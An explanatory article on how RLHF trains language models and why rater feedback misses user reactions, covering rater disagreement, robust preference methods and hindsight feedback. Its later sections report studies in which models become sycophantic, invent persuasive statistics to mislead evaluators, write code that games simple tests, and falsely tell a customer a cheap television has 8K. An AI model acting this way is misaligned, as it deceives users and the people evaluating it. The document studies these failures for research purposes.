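# Why AI Models Trained on Human Feedback Surprise the People They Work With

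## What happens when a model trained on human feedback meets a person?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare several of the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the first model so that the second scores its outputs highly. The method is useful for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, like helpfulness or a fitting tone. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model using RLHF.

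Most of these judgements concern one answer at a time. A rater reads a request and some candidate replies, picks the best, and moves on to someone else's request. But a person using the finished model may object to the reply, misread it, act on it or leave, and that determines what the model has to respond to next.

### The training procedure

A language model is first trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting model is knowledgeable but awkward to use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered George W. Bush, then continued with scraps of web text about gambling law and calendar years. Tülu 3, a model trained further with RLHF and other methods, named Bush, gave the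 dates of his two terms and stopped.

The standard recipe for getting from one to the other comes from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who first wrote demonstrations, or good answers to prompts (the text a user sends). The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

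Writing a good answer takes time, and for something like tone there is no single correct answer to write. Comparing answers is easier, so the second step relies on comparisons. On some 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. They then fitted a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number r. The fit rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

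P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only differences between scores carry information. Adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

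The choices also vary from one labeler to another. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by labelers whose data they hadn't been trained on.

In the third step the language model becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule for choosing an output given what has happened so far. It receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and an algorithm shifts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average of

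r(prompt, answer) − β × (drift from the starting model)

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model produced in the first step. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that earlier model. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and strong optimization will push the policy toward outputs where the approximation fails. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

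Training on human feedback worked very well by its own measure, which is whether people prefer the model's answers. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Human raters are now one source of reward among several. When a task has a checkable result, a program can score it by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes these verifiable rewards as cheaper and less subjective for mathematics and code, and makes a case for AI judges in areas like safety, teaching and the quality of explanations. In those areas, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a language model assesses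 an answer on each criterion and a formula combines the results into one number. This makes the reward depend heavily on the judge. Other AI judges work from general principles. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the judge receives the full constitution published for Anthropic's Claude models, one prompt and several candidate answers, and is instructed to explain in two or three sentences which answer is best and then give that answer's number.

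Companies combine these signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's rewards take into account, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The company adds that every signal "has its quirks". Replacing a human rater with a rubric or an AI judge makes scoring far cheaper, but it doesn't by itself let the scorer see what the user does next.

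### One answer, or a closed loop

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to move a flight to Friday. The customer is busy until noon that day but doesn't say so. The airline has a 7 a.m. flight with no change fee and a 3 p.m. flight with a small fee, and the assistant offers the 7 a.m. flight.

A rater who sees this request and this reply has every reason to approve. The day is right, the change is free, the tone is polite. A rubric would probably pass it as well. But the real customer now has to react, and could do so in a number of ways:

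- explain about noon and ask for something later;
- write "no" and nothing else, which leaves open whether the time, the day or the airline is the problem;
- assume that 7 a.m. is the only flight on offer, and give up;
- confirm without noticing the time, and find out on Thursday night.

Each of these puts the assistant in a different situation, and in the last two it may never get a chance to repair anything.

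Standard RLHF leaves out the person's reply by design. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in what they call a bandit environment, a name that comes from slot machines, where one pull brings one payout. The environment presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The next prompt usually comes from a dataset, so the model's completion, as Lambert puts it, "does not define the next prompt". *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) still describes this single-turn form of RLHF as widely adopted.

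Such models can still be trained on conversations. The prompt can be a long exchange with a real person, including complaints and changes of mind, and the model writes the next reply. But the training doesn't include the person's reaction to that reply. Any complaints in the prompt respond to what another model, or an earlier version of this one, wrote.

A closed loop is an interaction in which the model's output changes what the person does, and the person's reaction becomes the model's next input. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) writes this as an alternating series x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂, ..., where each a is a message from the model and each x is the input it receives, normally the user's message. In a single-turn interaction, the reward is a function of the prompt and the answer, but in a closed loop it can also depend on the next x, so a customer's "no" can lower the reward for the offer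 that prompted it.

In reinforcement learning terms, this makes the person part of the environment, which is everything outside the policy that responds to its actions. Lambert introduces the idea with a thermostat. The policy switches the heater on or off, the room warms or cools, and the new temperature becomes the policy's next input. The thermostat doesn't control the physics of the room, but the physics is the same every day, so a thermostat can learn it by trial and error. For an assistant, the equivalent of the physics is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next message, given the conversation so far and the latest reply. In the customer's case, that rule depends on a noon appointment the assistant hasn't been told about and on how carefully people read messages on their phones.

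*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics tutor that makes a small mistake in its first message. A real pupil will probably object or get confused, and the lesson will then differ from any recorded lesson that went well. A model trained only on recordings of good lessons has had no practice at continuing from there. One remedy is to let models practise on simulated users, provided the simulations behave enough like people.

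### Calibration, and two kinds of surprise

A model is calibrated to human reactions if the probability it gives each reaction is close to how often people react that way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 customers with the same request get the 7 a.m. offer, and that 50 ask for a later flight, 30 accept happily, 15 leave and 5 accept by mistake. A calibrated model would give these reactions probabilities close to 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. It still couldn't tell which kind of customer it was talking to, but that uncertainty is useful because it gives the model a reason to mention both flights or ask about times first. A model that acted as if nearly everyone would accept would not have that reason.

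In discussions of language models, "calibration" usually means something else. A model is well calibrated about facts if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. RLHF can damage this calibration, and Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that it did so for GPT-4 on question-answering. They suggest this is partly because reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving the top-scoring output nearly every time, whereas its earlier training rewarded it for matching the proportions found in text. That finding concerns questions with right answers, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4 anticipated its users. A model can have either ability without the other. The airline's assistant could know the timetable perfectly and still be badly wrong about what people do when offered a 7 a.m. flight.

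A person and a model can surprise each other. The person may see behaviour they did not expect. The model may receive a reaction unlike the inputs that shaped its policy, so nothing in its training made a sensible response likely. Calling this "surprise" is shorthand and does not imply that the model feels anything.

For *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers gave problems to models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning and replied to wrong answers with little more than "try again". The models were good at solving problems but poor at revising their answers. When the researchers' own single-turn model got a question wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in nearly 70% of cases. This figure covers only persistent failures, so it gives little indication of how often users would encounter the problem. But a dissatisfied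 user can easily type "try again" and expect the model to try something different, and single-turn training never includes such follow-up messages.

The surprises can also occur separately. An assistant may handle a reply unlike anything in its training so well that the customer notices nothing. Or it may do exactly what its training rewarded, on a familiar request, and still startle the customer, for instance by rebooking the flight at once when the customer only wanted to know what was available. Because each message affects the next, one surprise can also lead to the other. A customer who has said "no" and received the same 7 a.m. offer with a warmer apology is likely to write something even less like the messages in the assistant's training.

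### The claim to test

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, generalize this point. They observe that the predominant approach to safety in human–AI interaction is to fine-tune a model until its outputs agree better with human examples or feedback. They argue that this approach focuses on the wrong thing, because the consequences of an output "cannot be determined in isolation" from how people respond over time. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl. Nobody would flag that sentence as dangerous, but the child takes a metal bowl and puts it in the microwave. Adding the words "microwave-safe" would have prevented this, but seeing the need for them requires thinking a few steps ahead.

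Bajcsy and Fisac draw on control engineering, the field used to certify aircraft and autonomous cars, and describe the interaction in its terms. Each exchange changes the state of the world, the person's internal state (beliefs and intentions), and the AI's internal state, which is its running estimate of everything else. The AI generally has no access to the person's internal state or to the rule by which the person chooses what to do. The noon appointment is part of this hidden information. Bajcsy and Fisac prefer to plan for the worst reaction that remains plausible rather than ask for a calibrated model of people, and they build their proposed runtime safeguard on that choice.

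They support the thesis with a mathematical framework and hypothetical cases, but report no experiment comparing the two ways of judging outputs. The weak form of the thesis, that the results of advice depend on what people do with it, is hard to deny. The strong form, that judging answers one at a time leaves out enough to matter in practice, is open to a serious objection, because raters can anticipate what people will do with an answer. A thoughtful rater might realize that many customers can't make the 7 a.m. offer and prefer a reply that lists both flights. If raters do this well, the score for a single answer already includes a fair estimate of its consequences, and taking people's actual responses into account adds little.

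Much depends on how well raters, and the reward models and AI judges that stand in for them, predict other people's reactions. The InstructGPT project offers an early hint that this is hard. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to do their best to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, but acknowledged that labelers who saw only the prompt could get this wrong. For a time they also had labelers mark whether an output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output.

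## Whose reactions are in the training data, and whose are missing?

How well raters can guess other people's reactions depends partly on who the raters are.

Customers of OpenAI's programming interface wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT's comparisons, and the labelers wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues recruited the labelers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. As part of a screening test, candidates ranked several answers, and the researchers checked how often the rankings matched their own. The 73% agreement rate therefore describes people the researchers had picked partly for sharing their judgement. To save money, the researchers assigned most comparisons to only one labeler each, so for most prompts the data cannot show whether other labelers would have disagreed.

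Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. In one part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other they chose the less harmful one, according to *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023). If a user asks for help with something dangerous, the two instructions can call for opposite choices.

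### What PRISM showed about people and countries

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from a much broader group. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants wrote their own prompts, and up to four of 21 language models replied. Participants rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which set a score from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. The researchers gave no guidelines on what counted as a good answer.

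The models ranked differently depending on who rated them. Compared with the overall order, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants from the US, a small Llama 2 model fell seven among those from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. Some of this is chance, because the top ten models were close enough for random samples of 100 people to reorder them. Participants also chose different topics, but they still disagreed when their prompts were nearly identical, for instance when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

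No model was most people's favourite. In the US sample, the most popular model was participants' top choice 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups pick one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose instead of 100 representative Americans, the results were slightly better for the US sample as a whole but worse for its non-white members.

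PRISM also has gaps. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated. The study's rules let only the model with the highest first score continue the conversation, so the data contain no replies to the opening answers that people liked less. Participants also had to send that model at least one more message, so the data don't show who would have stopped after the first answer.

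### Do experts agree more?

If ordinary raters disagree, a developer might hire experts. Jafari, Rust and colleagues tested how well that works for mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026). They wrote prompts covering problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and collected 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide. Each then rated every answer alone, without knowing which model wrote it, on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

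Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Values for the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The value across all eight was 0.269, so measurement error and differences between raters accounted for about 73% of the variation. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the values, but none exceeded 0.556.

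The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer set out the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Expert A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Both had understood the scale but wanted different things from the model. In interviews afterwards, C explained that the model had to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional to get a high mark. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

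The raters interviewed tried to anticipate what people would do with an answer, and their accounts suggest why this is hard even for thoughtful raters. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and not try again. But B also said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." Conscientious raters can therefore give conflicting scores, and they have to score the answer before anyone knows how things turned out.

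The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the US, and each rated every answer once, so it can't show how consistently each would rate the same answer again. The figures also probably overstate the problem for RLHF, because this version of the intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness as disagreement. If one rater scores every answer a point lower than another, the correlation falls, even though both would pick the same winner from any pair. Asking raters to compare answers removes that part of the disagreement, but it wouldn't help much on the boundaries scale, where C gave nearly every answer a 2, which gives little reason to prefer one answer to another.

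Disagreement was also larger on some dangerous topics. Individual scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the average by 0.598 points on the paper's measure, compared with 0.461 for answers about ADHD. The abstract lists suicide and self-harm as the most disputed category, but in the detailed results disagreement was slightly higher for answers about hallucinations, at 0.602.

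### One shared preference, plus noise

Standard reward models have no place for different standards like these. The sigmoid formula used to fit them is a special case of a more general rule, the Boltzmann model:

P(choose option i) = exp(k × uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k × uⱼ)

Here uᵢ is the value of option i to the person choosing, and k sets how reliably they pick the better option. At k = 0 they choose at random, and as k grows they almost always choose the best. With two options and k = 1, the rule reduces to the sigmoid. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational, because the person knows what they want but makes random mistakes, mostly when the options are close in value. Fitting a single reward model to everybody's choices also assumes that they all want the same thing.

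*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) justifies the model by noting that it follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to pick the distribution that adds the least information beyond what is already known. The model also makes the mathematics manageable.

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that real feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. Experts and novices differ in what they can judge reliably. A doctor assessing medical information will probably be more careful than someone trying out a phone assistant. Raters also learn, tire and lose interest as they go. In a summary with the same title, Lindner (2023) writes that the usual model instead gives people fixed preferences and a constant level of noise. The 2022 paper calls for research and reports no experiments. Lindner and El-Assady concede that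 more realistic models of people would probably make reinforcement learning harder.

Collecting more data averages out raters' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. If raters regularly mistake length for thoroughness, more comparisons will only reinforce the reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) states that the underlying problem is that if the Boltzmann model can't explain what people do even when their goals are known, nobody can use it to infer the right goals from their behaviour.

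### What averaging hides

Even perfectly honest and accurate raters can mislead a reward model if they want different things. Take two answers, A and B, and count the value of B as zero for everyone. For 60% of people A is slightly better, worth +1. The other 40% are badly served by A, which is worth −10 to them. The average effect of choosing A is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

Now suppose that each rater simply picks the answer that is better for them. A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the reward model fits that figure:

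sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model scores A higher because the comparisons record only which option was preferred, not by how much. If A had hurt the 40% by just 0.1 each, the average effect would have been +0.56, but the comparisons would have been the same.

Reinforcement learning can then make an answer with a modest lead almost certain. With a drift penalty β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / β). If A and B start equally likely and β is 0.1, A becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely as B, so about 98% of the time the model gives A, the answer that harms 40% of people.

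Some mistakes by the raters would help. If each person chose according to the sigmoid formula, using their own values, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, because they only slightly prefer it. The 40% would almost never pick it. A would then win about 44% of comparisons, putting B slightly ahead. So inconsistent choices can show how strongly people feel, if their choices really do follow the formula.

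Siththaranjan and colleagues call the general problem hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

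They prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. This sometimes gives the same order as ranking by average value, for example when hidden context adds the same well-behaved kind of random variation to every answer. But they prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

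The proof does not apply when people report how much they care, as they do with PRISM's slider, but two people who care equally may choose different numbers, such as 60 and 80. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because the people who hold them may be extremists.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score for each answer with a distribution of scores. In one version the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

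Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts both outputs to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the other version, called categorical, the model assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced scores. That allows two separate clumps, which the sixty–forty example needs and a bell curve can't represent.

A's record against many other answers can reveal the clumps, though a comparison with B alone can't. A wins 60% of the time against any rival that everyone values between −10 and +1, however good or bad the rival is. An ordinary answer beats the poor rivals and loses to the good ones, so A's steady win rate is a sign of divided opinion. But it doesn't show how badly the unhappy group fares unless the data include other answers that are nearly as bad.

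Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on HH-RLHF, concealing which instruction the raters had followed. For each dataset they computed r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. With the mean-and-deviation version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness part and 0.77 for the harmlessness part, but 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined value showed that the method had detected an unrecorded influence on the raters' choices.

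They then scored pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe answer and a harmful one. A cautious developer can use a low point on the distribution as the score, so that divided opinion counts against an answer. Here that point was the level with only 1% of the probability below it.

| Reward model trained on both parts | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
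|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit comes from the caution, because without it both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one. These figures measure how reward models score ready-made answers, and a chat assistant trained on those scores might behave differently. The hidden split was also between two sets of instructions, and differences between people are probably less clear-cut.

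### Training for the people served worst

A developer who knows which groups the raters belong to can optimize for the worst-served group directly. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes learning a separate reward for each group and then choosing the policy that maximises

(lowest average reward in any group) − β × (drift from the starting model)

In the sixty-forty example, the lowest group value is −10 for A and 0 for B, so B wins. This works if the group rewards reflect the real stakes. When the rewards come from comparisons, the −10 has to be inferred from how consistently the unhappy group rejects A, which again relies on the assumption about noise.

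*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies a similar idea to training without a separate reward model. The best-known such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly so that its probabilities favour the answers raters preferred. The group-robust version gives more weight to the groups the model currently fits worst. In a test with Google's Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey answers from different countries, it improved accuracy for the worst-fitting group and narrowed the gap between groups. The survey answers record what people think about public questions, which may be a poor guide to how they react to a chatbot.

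Often nobody has recorded the groups. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, protect against a range of possible populations without group labels. Let P₀ be the distribution of the training data, covering prompts, answers and choices. Instead of minimising the average loss on P₀, they solve

min over models of [ max over P within distance ρ of P₀ of (average loss on P) ]

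A larger ρ allows future users to differ more from the raters. Xu and colleagues measure this difference in two ways. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst case reweights the training examples in proportion to exp(loss / τ), so at τ = 1 an example whose loss is two points higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points would have to move to turn one distribution into another. With this distance, their algorithm approximates the worst case by penalising the model when small changes to an example would sharply change the loss on it.

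In the sixty–forty example, the reweighting gives extra influence to the 40% whose choices the model fits badly. At τ = 1, A's lead falls from 0.41 to 0.20. A smaller τ pushes it closer to zero, but no setting puts B ahead, because the loss still includes only which option each person chose. The reweighting can make a model less sure of the majority's choice, but it can't account for the minority having far more at stake.

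In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it as the preferences shifted toward anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse, while both robust versions held steady. In other experiments, they trained Llama models on preferences from ArmoRM, a reward model with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and verbosity, and evaluated them on a different mix of qualities or on standard benchmarks. On the benchmarks, reweighting raised an 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but its score on a test of multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. The results show that the robust versions can resist shifts the researchers defined, but they give only indirect evidence about new groups of people, because reward models supplied the preferences in every experiment.

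Robust training also seemed to require much more data. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for ordinary DPO. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) proved that robust training can match ordinary DPO's rate under suitable conditions. Their version also draws fresh answers from the current model at each step, but a reward function scores those answers and no user replies to them.

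*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) guards against three changes at once: a different mix of groups, different prompts, and different preferences over the same answers. Its "groups" are clusters of similar text, not groups of people. In a test that changed the mix of clusters, a small Qwen model trained with ordinary DPO got 76.2% of choices right in the worst cluster. Reweighting the clusters alone raised this to 76.8%, protecting against changed prompts alone raised it to 80.4%, and the full method raised it to 81.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from protecting against changed prompts. With a small Llama model, reweighting alone made no difference.

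### People nobody sampled

None of these methods can supply the preferences of a group that is absent from the data. Distributional preference learning estimates the spread of opinion only among the people who rated. *MaxMin-RLHF* needs comparisons from each group to learn its reward. Reweighting changes the influence of existing examples, so it can't help a group that has none. In Jian and Yang's analysis, the guarantee depends on the number of examples from the smallest group, so it doesn't hold when a group has no examples.

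The Wasserstein version can include examples that nobody collected, as long as they are close to the real ones. It searches for the small change that would hurt the model most. This change may resemble what a missing group wants, but nothing in the method makes that likely. Jian and Yang also keep the pairs of answers fixed and vary only the choices between them, which doesn't help if neither answer would have suited a person.

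The remaining option is to ask more people and record who gave which feedback. Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before rating, and that developers keep the scores separated by approach instead of averaging them. That would supply the group labels that *MaxMin-RLHF* needs. A broader sample needn't be expensive. Paying PRISM's participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each cost roughly £15,000.

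Paid studies reach only people who sign up and stay to the end. Feedback from live users could fill some of the gap, but it is scarce and may not include a comparison. A customer who closes an airline's chat after being offered a 7 a.m. flight, for example, hasn't compared that offer with anything.

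## What goes wrong when people rate an answer before its consequences arrive?

A rater can want exactly what the customer wants and still approve bad advice. If a model recommends a 7 a.m. flight, the rater has to score the recommendation before anyone knows whether the flight suits the customer. The score reflects how the rater expects things to turn out, and much of that expectation comes from the answer itself. A model can therefore earn approval by giving better advice or by making its advice look better than it is.

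### Answers that only look right

Researchers first measured this problem with questions that already had a right answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear even when it is less accurate or against their interests. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, but they also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

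Sharma and colleagues also compared two answers to each of 266 misconceptions, one that agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why. Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. For the hardest ones, the reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the agreeable answer 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so the result shows that good writing can fool a neutral rater, but it doesn't measure how much people like hearing that they are right.

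Later work found a smaller and less consistent preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement with a user's claim. They measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. For mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, though, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so a developer's choice of dataset matters a great deal. The prompt can also increase inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before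 the question raised it by about seven points, with no further training.

Raters also approve wrong answers that don't flatter anybody. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the answers. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgements. RLHF made raters more likely to approve the models' answers, but the answers were barely more correct. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

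| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more persuasive evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. The experiment's design partly explains the second result, because the programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, a choice meant to imitate a hurried evaluator. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that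 the reward caused the problem.

More time or better tools would help raters catch errors like these, because the evidence already exists. But when someone asks which television to buy, some of the evidence for judging the answer becomes available only after the television arrives.

### Rewarding the customer's hopes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, analyse this second situation. They define the benefit of advice as the value of everything that happens after the conversation, with later events counting for less:

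U = Σ γᵗ × r(state of the world at time t, person's action at time t)

Here r is how good each moment is for the person, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later moments. At the end of a conversation nobody can observe U, so a rater has to estimate it. There are two ways to do so:

- foresight value = expected U, given what the rater believes after the conversation;
- hindsight value = expected U, given a separate simulator's estimate of the facts.

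The model's message influences both values by affecting what the person does next. It also influences the foresight value by affecting how good that action appears. Training on foresight ratings therefore rewards a model for raising expectations, whether or not the outcome improves. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

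In one of the paper's test cases, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see details that the customer can't. Option A has 8K and costs $1,860, option B costs $1,010 but its resolution isn't listed, and option C has 8K and costs $1,438. An assistant trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K, and the customer chose it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

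In the study, buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Any other purchase scores the lowest price at which the customer could have got the feature, divided by the price paid. The two ratings can reverse. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all televisions with no listed resolution have 8K, and that the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that B has it. If B has 8K, a customer who bought C has overpaid, and C scores 1,010 / 1,438, or about 0.70. Otherwise C scores 1.

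| Conversation | Value the customer expects | Average value in fact |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, customer buys B | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 |
| Honest answer, customer buys C | 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 | 0.85 |

The false claim gets the higher rating at the end of the chat because it raised the customer's confidence from 50% to 95%. It didn't change the television, so the honest answer gets the higher rating if the customer waits until after delivery to judge.

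### Showing raters the outcome

As a remedy, Liang and colleagues propose hindsight feedback, which the rater gives after seeing what followed from the model's advice. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and letting people act on bad advice to see what happens raises ethical problems, so they simulate the outcomes. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy. A world model, which predicts what happens next, then supplies the result. With "partial hindsight" the customer learns whether the purchased product has the required feature, and with "oracle hindsight" the customer sees the full details of every option. The customer says which shop gave better service only after receiving this information. Developers can use that choice as an ordinary training comparison, either to fit a reward model or directly in DPO.

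The formal result concerns how far ahead the rater has to see. If the rater sees N steps of the future, the part left out can change the difference in value between two conversations by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest r − lowest r) / (1 − γ)

With r between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 18 for N = 0 and about 0.09 for N = 50. A rater who sees far enough ahead will therefore choose almost like one who has seen everything. The proof assumes that the rater is noisily rational, that r has fixed limits and that the outcomes shown are the right ones. It limits the error from stopping the simulation too early, but does not limit the error from simulating badly.

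For the experiments, Liang and colleagues built a shop with ten kinds of product, each described by a price and eight features. They trained small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons and tested them on 1,200 new scenarios. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction rating | Actual benefit |
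|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

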